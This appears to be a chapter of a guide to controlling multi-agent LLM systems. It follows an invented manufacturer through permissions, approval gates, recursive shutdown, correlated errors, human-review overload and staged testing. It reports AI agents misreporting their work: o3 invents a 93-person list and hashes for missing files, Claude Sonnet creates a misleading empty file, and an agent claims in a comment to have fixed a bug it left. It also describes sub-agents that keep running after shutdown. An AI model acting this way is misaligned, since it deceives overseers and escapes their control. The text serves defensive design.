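An agent that lacks permission to do something can ask an agent with permission to do it. The second agent may comply because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. In the manufacturer's system, the production agent can't buy materials, but it could ask the procurement agent to order extra steel. The procurement agent might assume that a manager had approved the request.

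**Narrowed permissions** reduce this risk. When an agent delegates a task, it passes on only the authority the task requires, and never more than it has itself. Suppose the procurement agent can spend $500,000 a week and starts a sub-agent to buy bolts. It could limit the sub-agent to $5,000, one supplier and a deadline of Friday. If the sub-agent misreads the quantity, it can spend at most $5,000. The limit should apply to total spending, because an agent can get around a limit on each order by splitting its purchases.

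Agents also need to recheck their authority before each important action. Reid and colleagues describe a fictional company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the corrected limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

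Controls can also limit the data an agent receives. An agent that drafts letters, for example, can't leak names and birth dates if it receives only placeholders for them. Separate software then inserts the real values if the recipient is allowed to see them.

**An approval gate** holds an action until a person or a trusted program approves it. It can stop a cascade or a purchase that nobody authorised. The reviewer, like the verifier, needs independent evidence. If the human buyer sees only the order and the forecast, she will have little reason to object because the two will match.

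People can't review everything that agents do, so the firm should send reviewers only the actions that are costly, unusual or hard to reverse. Fixed rules can handle the rest. Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Undoing and stopping

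Rollback limits the damage from a cascade by returning the system to an earlier state. Software saves checkpoints during a long task, and when somebody finds an error, engineers restore the last checkpoint they know was correct. They have to restore the agents' memories and shared files as well as the forecast, because if the figure of 105,000 stays in the production agent's memory, it may reappear in the next plan.

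Rollback can restore a factory schedule, but it can't take back an order that a supplier has already received. Purchases therefore need a *cancellation window*, a period in which the firm can withdraw before the commitment becomes final.

Shutting down an agent may not stop other agents it has started. Suppose managers discover that the forecast was wrong and shut down the procurement agent while one of its sub-agents is negotiating with a steel supplier. The sub-agent could carry on and sign the contract unsupervised.

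Recursive shutdown addresses this failure. When an agent receives an order to stop, it sends a stop signal to every sub-agent it has started, and each sub-agent does the same. A crashed agent can't send this signal, so sub-agents also need a time limit after which they stop by themselves. The platform can cap how many agents run at once and how many resources they use, which limits the damage from any that keep running.

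### Infrastructure outside the agents

Many of these controls depend on systems outside the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares changing an agent's behaviour to training drivers, and building agent infrastructure to building traffic lights and roundabouts, because roads need both. The paper divides this infrastructure by function into attribution, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm.

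Attribution connects an action to an agent and to someone who can answer for it. *Identity binding* verifies a person or company and links them to the agent, without necessarily making their name public. *Certification* lets others check claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An *agent ID* identifies a particular running copy of the agent and can include its identity binding and certifications.

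The manufacturer needs a simple version of this even for its own four agents. If they all use one purchasing account, nobody can tell from the log which one placed an order. Each agent should have its own account and a named owner. Sometimes no single agent is at fault, as with the unsold game consoles, so Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to particular roles before anything goes wrong.

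Infrastructure can shape interactions in several ways:

- *Agent channels* separate agents' traffic from people's. If malicious instructions start spreading between agents, a service can close the agent channel and stay open to human customers.
- *Oversight layers* combine a monitor, which detects when an agent needs attention, with an interface through which somebody can intervene. An approval gate is one use of such a layer.
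- *Communication protocols* set the rules and provide the addresses that agents need to exchange messages.
- *Commitment devices* make promises enforceable. For example, a buyer's agent can place a payment in escrow, where a third party holds it until the goods arrive.

Organisations rely on incident reports to detect harm and on rollbacks to remedy it. The organisation that runs an agent may not see the harm it does to another organisation's agent, so Chan and colleagues propose that both agents and people should be able to report incidents. Rollback can include reversing a payment or deleting a harmful message before other agents read it.

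An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas oversight layers and rollback can help the first firm that installs them. A firm with a small budget therefore has good reason to start with oversight and rollback.

### What exists in 2026

Much of this infrastructure already exists for use inside a single organisation. According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards cover the technology needed to link each agent to an accountable person. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that some software for building agents included an oversight layer, and that Google had released A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

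Infrastructure that works between organisations is patchier, with payments among the more advanced areas. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time.

Agents on the open web have much less to rely on. Standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. No single operator can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms.

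Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) also describe agent infrastructure as early-stage. They propose registries that would work much like those for car licence plates. An agent's owner would register it and receive an identifier that reveals nothing by itself. If the agent caused harm, the registry could trace the identifier to a legally responsible person or company. Each counterparty would decide how much to check, so it might ignore identity in a small transaction but ask for proof of authority before a large transfer. The scheme could begin with existing and proposed standards, without a new law.

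Registration doesn't help with an agent whose owner never registered it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such agents with canaries, distinctive pieces of content that the agent takes in and its vendor can later search for. Simple canaries use particular words, and stronger ones rely on meaning, so they survive paraphrasing. An owner who tries to filter them out also makes the agent worse at its task. The method needs the vendor's cooperation, so it presumably can't trace an agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines.

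### Who can act

The organisation can apply all of these controls itself under singular governance, but under federated governance any control that extends beyond its own agents has to come from the agreement between the organisations or from the infrastructure they share.

| Failure | Singular governance | Federated governance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misunderstand a message | The organisation sets one schema | The agreement defines the terms, and shared infrastructure enforces the schema |
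| An agent exceeds its authority | The organisation narrows permissions and adds an approval gate | Each organisation does this for its own agents, and shared infrastructure delays deals so that people can intervene |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | The organisation sets quotas | The agreement sets limits, and shared infrastructure enforces them |
| Nobody can trace the cause | The organisation keeps one log | Each organisation signs its own records, and a shared identity system lets investigators join them |
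| The failure appears only when agents interact | The organisation tests its agents together | The agreement requires joint tests in a shared environment |

Agents can share a schema and still interpret its fields differently. The agreement has to define terms such as "delivery date", because software will accept a date whichever meaning the sender intended.

Some controls work only if everyone has to adopt them. If sellers' agents in an online marketplace learn to keep prices high by matching one another's increases, the sellers profit, so they have little reason to look for the problem. Similarly, an organisation that limits its own agents' use of a shared resource may leave more for the others to take. Reid and colleagues therefore want the common rules to require such controls, along with shared monitoring for patterns across all the agents.

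The manufacturer governs all four of its agents, so it can install a range check without asking anyone. A cancellation window needs the agreement of its suppliers, which are separate companies and will probably want to be paid for it.

### The risk that remains

The engineers consider three controls for the misread forecast. The controls' effects and costs are invented, like the firm's other numbers. A range check holds back any forecast of more than twice last year's sales and stops 95% of events. Human approval of large orders stops 80%. A cancellation window stops none, but reduces the average loss from $400,000 to $80,000.

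The directors' limits are one event every two years and an expected loss of $250,000 a year.

| Controls | Events a year | Expected loss a year | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | $2,160,000 | No |
| Human approval | 1.08 | $432,000 | No |
| Cancellation window | 5.4 | $432,000 | No |
| Range check | 0.27 | $108,000 | Yes |
| Range check and cancellation window | 0.27 | $21,600 | Yes |

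Of the three controls, only the range check is sufficient by itself. It would still meet both limits if it stopped only 91% of events. Human approval and the cancellation window leave the same expected loss, but with the window the factory would still be disrupted more than five times a year. A recovery control alone could not meet the frequency limit, however much it reduced the loss from each event.

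The firm could combine the range check with human approval, but the two would probably miss some of the same errors. For example, a misreading of 10.5K as 15K is small enough to pass the range check and would probably look normal to a buyer. If the two controls missed errors independently, only 0.054 events a year would remain (5.4 × 0.05 × 0.2), but the firm shouldn't count on that figure unless it has tested them together.

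Adding the cancellation window to the range check would save

0.27 events × ($400,000 − $80,000) = $86,400 a year

The window costs $120,000 a year, so the directors decide against it. Without the range check, it would have saved $1.73 million a year. The firm should therefore work out what each control adds to those it has already decided to keep.

This decision depends on the directors' criteria. Under the ALARP rule, they would probably have to buy the window, because $120,000 isn't *far* more than $86,400. The decision is also close on cost alone, because the window would pay for itself if the range check stopped less than about 93% of events, leaving more than 0.375 a year.

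The residual risk is also uncertain. With the range check, the earlier range of 1.5 to 14 events a year falls to about 0.07 to 0.7, and the top of that range is above the limit of 0.5. The directors can therefore be less confident that the remaining risk is acceptable than they were that the original risk needed treatment. Many of the errors that pass the check will be small and will probably cost less than $400,000 each, so the $108,000 estimate may be too high.

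The directors choose the range check and retain the remaining risk. At 0.27 events a year, there is about a 24% chance of at least one event in any year, so a single surplus order wouldn't prove that the check had failed. The directors should record the estimate, its range and their reason for rejecting the cancellation window. They should also list the forecasts that the check can't assess, such as those for new products, which have no sales from last year to compare with.

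## How well controls work and what risks they add

The directors chose the range check because they expect it to stop 95% of events, but nobody has tested this on the firm's own forecasts. Researchers have tested some controls on other groups of agents, and the results show which ones tend to help and how a control can work less well than expected. Many other recommended controls seem never to have been tested.

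### Repairing a team with a faulty agent

Cemri and colleagues, who compiled the taxonomy of 14 failure modes, also tried to prevent some of those failures. They gave agents clearer role descriptions and changed how the groups were organised, and had an LLM annotator count each kind of failure before and after the changes. One result was a 15.6% improvement for ChatDev, a chain of agents that writes software. They concluded that such simple fixes were not enough to make the systems reliable, and that the remaining failures would require more fundamental design changes. Clear role descriptions are one of the few controls on Reid and colleagues' list with a measured effect, and that effect was modest.

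In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to write code, solve mathematics problems, translate sentences and judge texts.

Average performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where messages travel one way, by 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent sees several versions of the answer. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking is safer to use than the exact figures.

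The manufacturer's agents form a chain, so it might consider having two agents read each chart and a third compare their readings. But in the hierarchies tested, the fault was always in a lower-level agent. In a separate test on a simulated software company, the coding score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A hierarchy may therefore cope much less well when the agent at the top is wrong.

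Huang and colleagues then tested two controls. The first is an instruction telling every agent that it may challenge the messages it receives. The second is an inspector, an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. The table shows the share of 164 programming problems that a chain of three agents solved.

| | No added control | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
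| Coder with altered instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The best-known figure from the study is that the two controls recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

Even with both controls, the team failed on a quarter of the problems, because it had failed on almost as many before anyone interfered with it. The 96.4% is therefore not the share of all errors that the controls caught.

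The results without a faulty agent matter most for the manufacturer, because nobody planted the error in the misread chart. The team failed on 23.8% of problems through its own mistakes, and the two controls together reduced this only to 23.2%, although they repaired most of the damage from planted errors. A plausible explanation is that the agents all used the same model, so the checkers had trouble with the same problems as the coder. A control that performs well against planted errors could therefore still miss the misread chart.

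The agents also too readily believed that somebody had already fixed a problem. In one example, an agent left a bug in its code but added a comment saying it had fixed the bug, and the next agent approved the code. Comments like this misled all six systems. If the manufacturer adds a "checked" field to its forecasts, software should fill it in after a check, because an agent could write "yes" without checking anything.

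### Handoffs and checks between stages

Barrak's chains did much better with structured handoffs, although new prompts may explain part of the gain. Barrak also found that the vast majority of failures that later agents couldn't repair began with the first agent's plan. When planning for the coding questions, GPT-4o made an error in 11.02% of cases and Gemini in less than 1%. These results support putting the manufacturer's check directly after the forecasting agent. They also suggest that a better model for that agent might prevent more errors than another check would.

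A structured handoff can add failures when an agent can't produce the required format. *MASLab* reports that the formatting errors that stopped AgentVerse from starting many of its tasks also affected two other multi-agent methods. An automatic retry would fix some of them, but the firm should count how often an agent still gives no usable answer. A test that counts only wrong quantities would miss forecasts that arrive late or not at all because of these errors.

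*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested checks between the stages of a chain. When a check finds a false value, it marks the value as refuted and adds an instruction for the next agent to use a corrected figure. Factual accuracy improved substantially, but the quality score of the finished text fell. That score could not register the gain in accuracy, so it reflects only the drawbacks of the checks. The next agent also had to work out the right figure from the annotation. Supplying the figure from the original source might reduce the loss of quality, but this is still a proposal.

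The study did not compare these checks with structured handoffs, which might prevent some of the same errors by stopping agents from rewording one another's facts. The manufacturer therefore can't tell from the published results which would help it more, but it could find out by running the same charts through both.

### Dissenting agents

Some controls aim to stop agents from conforming to a wrong majority. In Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Adding a dissenting agent might therefore be an inexpensive and powerful control, but a firm should test it before relying on it. Asch's result applies to groups without labels, and Soffer and colleagues found that group labels affect how readily language models conform.

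Labelling the majority as outsiders made models resist it, but Soffer and colleagues point out that the models gave the majority's answer less weight because of its source, without checking any facts. Presumably the models would also discount outsiders who were right, so a firm that tests this control should include cases in which the majority is correct.

A control can also make conformity worse, and shortening the history that agents see might do so. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents factual questions and then showed them a unanimous majority for a different answer. When they hid an agent's own earlier answer, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to the majority on 89% of questions, compared with 8% when that answer was visible. Software that trims the history could remove the earlier answer that helps an agent hold its position. A safer version would shorten the other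 agents' arguments and keep each agent's first answer in view.

Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity as they answered. Many of the questions depended on an unstated intermediate fact, such as which country a landmark is in. Agents that had given in sometimes still represented the fact behind their original answer while stating the majority's answer. Matching answers after a discussion can therefore overstate how much the agents agree, which is another reason to record their votes beforehand.

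### Enforced rules and untested recommendations

To find out whether enforcing a rule helps, researchers have to compare enforcement with an unenforced rule as well as with no rule. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares all three in a simulated market where agents might collude. In the first condition, the agents simply maximise profit. In the second, their prompt forbids collusion, but nothing happens if they ignore it. In the third, software outside the agents monitors them, imposes penalties, and tells them each round whether they are under review and how to regain good standing.

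If collusion fell only in the last condition, the written rule alone would not explain the improvement, but it would still be unclear whether the penalties or the regular notices had caused it. The manufacturer can likewise compare its range check with an instruction telling the forecasting agent to double-check quantities. If the instruction works equally well, the firm doesn't need the software.

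Other controls have less evidence to support them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes punishing colluding agents by closing their communication channels, removing their access to shared memory or taking away tools. These penalties follow the logic of fines and bans for companies, but it's unclear how well that logic applies to an agent with no money or career to lose. Closing a channel also blocks legitimate messages.

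Reid and colleagues recommend labels on shared files, workload limits for reviewers and recursive shutdown, but don't report how much each one reduces failures. These controls may still be useful, and the effect of some controls is clear without an experiment. For example, an agent without purchasing authority can't sign a purchase order, provided the permission system works. Evidence matters more for controls that depend on how a model or a person responds, such as a dissenting agent or a human reviewer. When the manufacturer estimates its residual risk, it should assume that those controls reduce risk only slightly until it has tested them.

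### Why redundant checkers disappoint

A firm that doubts one checker may add two more. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of wrong forecasts. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same wrong forecast in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose half of each checker's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a blurred chart. (This share is invented.) If each checker misses a fraction *q* of errors, and a fraction *c* of those misses is common to all, the joint miss rate is approximately

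*cq* + ((1 − *c*)*q*)³ = 0.05 + 0.05³ ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times the first estimate. The first term doesn't depend on the number of checkers, so even a hundred of them would miss 5%. Two checkers would jointly miss about 5.25%, so the third adds almost nothing. Even if only a tenth of the misses were shared, the three would jointly miss about 1.1%, or 11 times the estimate that assumes independence.

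Redundancy also increases false alarms. If any one of the three can hold back a forecast, and each wrongly holds back 2% of sound forecasts, together they may hold back nearly 6% of them.

There is good evidence that different models fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 37 would have failed together on about one question in 137 billion. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, which would make every model look wrong, but hard questions are also likely to be hard for most models.

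Voting doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong option. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The manufacturer might get better results from one strong model than from a vote that includes several weaker ones.

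Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance. Averaging therefore removes only about 15% of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 53% at 0.2. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough, but a planner who consults all three models gets much less information than three independent forecasts would provide.

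Reid and colleagues cite a finding that two models give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models, but this figure comes from one leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice among the wrong answers would produce 33% agreement. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A firm that replaces its checkers with the most accurate model from each vendor may therefore make their errors more alike.

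**The 60% figure and the common share *c* in the calculation above measure different things.** The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas *c* helps determine how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each misread 100 of 1,000 charts. If their errors were independent, they would both misread about 10 charts and might give the same wrong number for 6. If they always failed on the same charts, they would both misread 100 and might give the same wrong number for 60. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but the second pair fails together ten times as often. To measure *c*, the manufacturer has to give its checkers the same wrong forecasts and count how many they all miss.

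### The list of 93 people

The search for the 93 invented contacts in the AI Village experiment shows that using models from different companies may not stop a false claim. The agents share a group chat and files, and each has its own computer, email account and memory. In May 2025, the organisers at AI Digest asked them to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

While the agents were planning the event, OpenAI's o3 invented the mailing list and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created the empty file that misled the others, when it could have replied that there was no such list. It named the file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox.

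AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* gives a day-by-day account, with a warning that a language model wrote the summary and may have made mistakes. According to this account, o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. These would have looked like technical proof to the other agents, but a hash is calculated from a file's contents, so nobody can calculate one for a file that doesn't exist.

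By day 63 of the experiment, viewers had told the agents that there was no list. On day 73, an organiser had to tell them again that an agent had hallucinated the lost responses and that they had all recorded the mistake in their memories. Three days later, Claude Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses that the agents had overlooked. About 25 people came to the event.

The agents' different training didn't protect them, because none of them independently judged whether the list existed. The request to Claude Sonnet was worded as if it did, and the file carried that assumption to the other agents. Model diversity helps much more when agents examine the same evidence separately than when one agent's output is the only evidence the others have. Reid and colleagues call diversity a real but limited barrier, which seems fair, since one case can't show whether a group built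 on a single model would have done even worse.

Memory helps explain why the corrections failed. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the Village can often catch a mistake during a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent treats it as fact. A correction in the chat doesn't remove that conclusion from the agents' memories, so if the manufacturer's managers correct a forecast, they should also search those memories for the old figure and delete it.

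The organisers eventually banned o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. The ban stopped o3 from adding more false information but did not remove what the other agents had already stored.

### Risks that controls add

**Human reviewers can become overloaded.** Reid and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Reviewers may trust an automated result and stop thinking about the task themselves, or get tired and approve requests by reflex. Over time, they may forget how to do the work they are supposed to check. These problems can't be detected from a log that records only whether somebody clicked "approve".

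Suppose the range check holds back 100 forecasts a year for the manufacturer's buyer to review. About 5 of these would cause an event, and the other 95 are sound forecasts for growing products. A buyer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time. If she also has to review 200 purchase orders in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the check holds back 95% of dangerous forecasts but she approves about a quarter of those, only about 70% are stopped.

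Reid and colleagues advise organisations to track how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. These figures can reveal a problem early. For example, if the buyer's average time per request falls from three minutes to ten seconds, she is probably no longer comparing orders with past sales. But a low rate of overruling could mean either that the agents are doing well or that nobody is really checking. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they stay in practice.

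**A standard model can spread one weakness to every system that uses it.** A company may approve a single well-tested model for all its agents and checkers to simplify security reviews and updates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* illustrates the risk with a simulated job market. Each firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had selected applicants independently, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰).

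If all 20 firms had used one model and the same ranking, 75% of applicants would have had no interview. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, even though their errors were correlated. Some of the shared rejections are also deserved, since good recruiters would agree that certain applicants don't suit the job. The cheapest compromise for the manufacturer is probably to use one model for most agents and a different model, or ordinary software, for the checks it relies on most.

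**Controls can make a system less useful.** The range check holds back 95 sound forecasts a year. If each delay costs $1,000 (another invented figure), the total is $95,000 a year, nearly as much as the $108,000 in expected losses that remain with the check in place. The check is still worth having because it prevents about $2 million in losses, but the directors should include the cost of delays when they compare it with other controls.

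In some organisations, the loss of usefulness is much larger. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise or guarantee. Organisations usually respond by restricting what the agents may do until the system fits an ordinary risk assessment, which tends to leave only narrow, procedural tasks. This can be the right decision. But if a firm restricts its agents so heavily that employees go back to an error-prone spreadsheet, it should also count the spreadsheet's errors when judging the restrictions.

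A control can also create false confidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy. The manufacturer's directors may worry less about surplus orders once they know a range check exists, and may even stop looking at the warehouse figures. If the check works worse than expected, the firm could take longer to notice surplus orders than it would have without the check.

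### Testing controls with seeded errors

One way to test a control is to give it errors on purpose. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known failures to the requests that reviewers see and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The engineers know the correct answers because they created the errors. They have to keep a separate record of the errors and remove each error before an agent can act on it, or the test may itself cause a surplus order.

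As with fault injection, the seeded errors should resemble real ones. A range check will stop almost every tenfold error, so the test also needs smaller errors, such as 10,500 misread as 15,000, about as often as they occur among real misreadings.

The size of the test also matters. The range check has to stop about 91% of events to keep the risk within the directors' limits. If it stops 95 of 100 seeded errors, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so the true rate could still be too low. If it stops 285 of 300, the interval is about 92% to 97%, which is entirely above the required rate. The larger test is practical because software can process 300 charts in an afternoon.

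Testing the buyer takes longer because she has to work under normal conditions. If half the requests in her queue were wrong, she would probably become much more careful. The engineers could instead add one or two errors a week without telling her which requests contain them. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. Someone first reviews the cases with plenty of time to establish the right answers, and the firm then compares these answers with what reviewers catch under their usual workload. The comparison shows which errors reviewers can find when they have enough time but miss during normal work.

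Suppose the manufacturer tests the range check and the buyer's review together, and they stop only 70% of the seeded errors. The residual risk changes as follows:

| Share of events stopped | Events a year | Expected loss a year | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (expected) | 0.27 | $108,000 | Yes |
| 91% | 0.49 | $194,000 | Yes |
| 70% (measured) | 1.62 | $648,000 | No |

The remaining risk is no longer within the directors' limits. They accepted it at 0.27 events a year, but the rate is now 1.62, more than three times their ceiling of one event every two years. The expected loss is also more than twice their limit of $250,000. The cancellation window they rejected costs $120,000 and would now save $518,400 a year, but it wouldn't be enough by itself because there would still be 1.62 events a year.

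They could also have a second person approve large orders, which they expect to stop 80% of events. If that person's misses were independent of the first control's, 0.324 events a year would remain, with an expected loss of $129,600, and the risk would be acceptable again. The engineers can check this by giving both controls the same 300 seeded errors. Suppose the first control misses 90 of them, and the second person also misses 40 of those 90, because a forecast of 15,000 looks normal to everybody. The two controls together would then leave

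5.4 × 40/300 = 0.72 events a year

and an expected loss of $288,000, which is still above both limits. A third person looking at the same forecasts might well miss the same errors. The firm would probably do better to have its sales offices send their figures in a data file, so that the forecasting agent no longer has to read a chart.

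## Revising the decision as a deployment grows

Suppose the manufacturer's sales offices need a year to replace their charts with data files. Until then, the remaining risk from its agents is above the directors' limits. The directors could switch the agents off, or they could allow a small amount of real work under close supervision, count the errors and decide again.

### Four stages of testing

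In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages. Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm than the one before, so the organisation has a chance to find failures while they are still contained and reversible.

| Stage | What the agents do | What the firm should know before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | They handle simplified problems, such as sharing a budget | Why any failures to cooperate happened |
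| Sandbox | They do realistic work without access to real suppliers | How often each known failure happens, and whether people can stop the agents |
| Pilot | They do some real work, with extra controls and more supervision | Whether the risk would meet the directors' limits without the extra supervision |
| Monitored deployment | They do the whole job while the firm watches for known failures and collects reports of new ones | This is the last stage, but the firm may have to return to an earlier one |

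The last column contains suggestions, because Reid and colleagues give only a general rule for moving to the next stage. New evidence should agree with what the earlier stages showed, and if it doesn't, the organisation should find out why before going further.

The manufacturer's tests with 2,000 charts and 50 injected errors belong to the sandbox stage. To start a pilot, the manufacturer has to show that a misreading can't do much damage, for example because a planner compares every forecast with its chart before any other agent sees it, but it doesn't have to prove that misreadings are rare. To remove the planner, it needs to know how often she prevented a loss.

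Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely. If the planner corrects a misread forecast before it reaches the procurement agent, the pilot can't show whether that agent would have questioned the figure.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends a gradual rollout and suggests limiting who uses the agents, which tools the agents have and which systems they can reach. It gives the example of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which introduced two coding assistants in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first, only GovTech staff could use them, and only on lower-risk systems. The assistants also had no access to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting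 agents to outside tools.

During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested a way for developers to connect to approved servers. It is now extending the assistants, first to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech's own developers will get the server connections first. This order should make problems easier to trace, because new users won't get the assistants and the connections at the same time.

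GovTech also relaxed one control because constant approval requests were tiring the people who had to answer them. It let users choose a sandbox in which the assistants can run some commands without approval. The case study illustrates how to limit a rollout, but it gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how much evidence is enough to widen one.

### A pilot of 500 forecasts

The manufacturer runs a pilot on 500 forecasts, which takes six months. The planner finds two misreadings. (These numbers are invented, like the firm's others.)

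Based on the sandbox tests, the estimated misreading rate is 0.2%, or one expected error in 500 forecasts. Applying the safety factor of 3 raises the rate to 0.6%, or three expected errors. The result was two errors, halfway between these predictions.

| Misreading rate | Expected errors | Chance of two or more | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (sandbox) | 1 | 26% | 92% |
| 0.6% (with safety factor) | 3 | 80% | 42% |

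If the sandbox rate is correct, two or more errors would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. If the higher rate is correct, two or fewer would happen 42% of the time. The pilot's result is not surprising enough to reject either rate. If the directors thought the two rates equally likely before the pilot, they should now think the higher one about 55% likely.

The engineers could have calculated beforehand that the result might be inconclusive. Zero errors would have cast doubt on the higher rate, which produces that result only 5% of the time. Four or more would have counted strongly against the sandbox rate, which produces that many only 2% of the time. But under either rate there was about a 60% chance of one, two or three errors, which would leave the question open.

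A pilot would need about 2,700 forecasts to tell the two rates apart with no more than a 5% chance of error either way. That would take nearly three years, and the sales offices will have stopped using charts by then. The firm could get an answer sooner by having the forecasting agent read other current charts from the same offices, including ones not needed for forecasts, and having a person check the results.

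The uncertainty matters because the directors' verdict now depends on it. Suppose they use both the original controls and a second person to approve large orders. In the earlier test, this combination missed 40 of 300 seeded errors. The remaining risk is then

1,000 forecasts × misreading rate × 0.9 × 40/300

| Misreading rate | Events a year | Expected loss a year | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
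| 0.2% (sandbox) | 0.24 | $96,000 | Yes |
| 0.4% (observed in the pilot) | 0.48 | $192,000 | Yes |
| 0.6% (with safety factor) | 0.72 | $288,000 | No |

The observed rate is just below the ceiling of 0.5 events a year, but the true rate could be well above it. The 95% interval for two errors in 500 runs is about 0.05% to 1.4%, or 0.06 to 1.7 events a year.

She could also combine the pilot with the sandbox test, which would give 6 misreadings in 2,500 charts, or 0.24%. That rate is reassuring only if charts in use are no harder to read than the test charts.

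The firm should therefore keep the planner's check and extend the pilot. It could let the agents order without her for products whose suppliers accept cancellations, since a mistake there would cost little. The directors would then learn something about how the other agents respond to misread forecasts, which they have not been able to see under the pilot so far.

### What should send a system back

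A system may have to repeat a stage it has already passed, because the evidence applies only to the version the firm tested. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance what triggers a review. Its list of triggers includes changes to the model or tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour or declining performance, and new legal requirements.

The amount of retesting should depend on which conclusions the change affects.

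| Change | What the firm can no longer assume | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | That any measured error rate still holds | Return to the sandbox |
| A reworded prompt | That the agent behaves as before | Repeat the chart and fault-injection tests |
| A new tool, such as email | That the agent can act only in the ways already examined | Look for new failure modes, then return to the sandbox |
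| A supplier's agent replaces its human negotiator | That the firm governs every agent | Simulate the negotiation, then test jointly with the supplier |
| More forecasts a year | That the yearly total is still acceptable | Recalculate the risk and evaluate it again |

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full review for model updates or changes in autonomy. This saves time, but it is hard to tell in advance which prompt changes are minor, as the group names in Soffer and colleagues' experiment showed. The manufacturer can safely reword a prompt without a committee meeting, but it should still run the test. Software can rerun the charts overnight, and a person needs to review the results only if they change.

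Growth can make a risk unacceptable even if every agent stays the same. At the sandbox rate, the agents and their controls produce 0.24 events a year from 1,000 forecasts. If the firm enters new markets and makes 2,500 forecasts, it should expect 0.6 events a year, which is above the ceiling. An alarm based only on the error rate wouldn't go off. The directors could decide that a larger company can tolerate more surplus orders, but they should raise the ceiling openly and before the number of forecasts increases.

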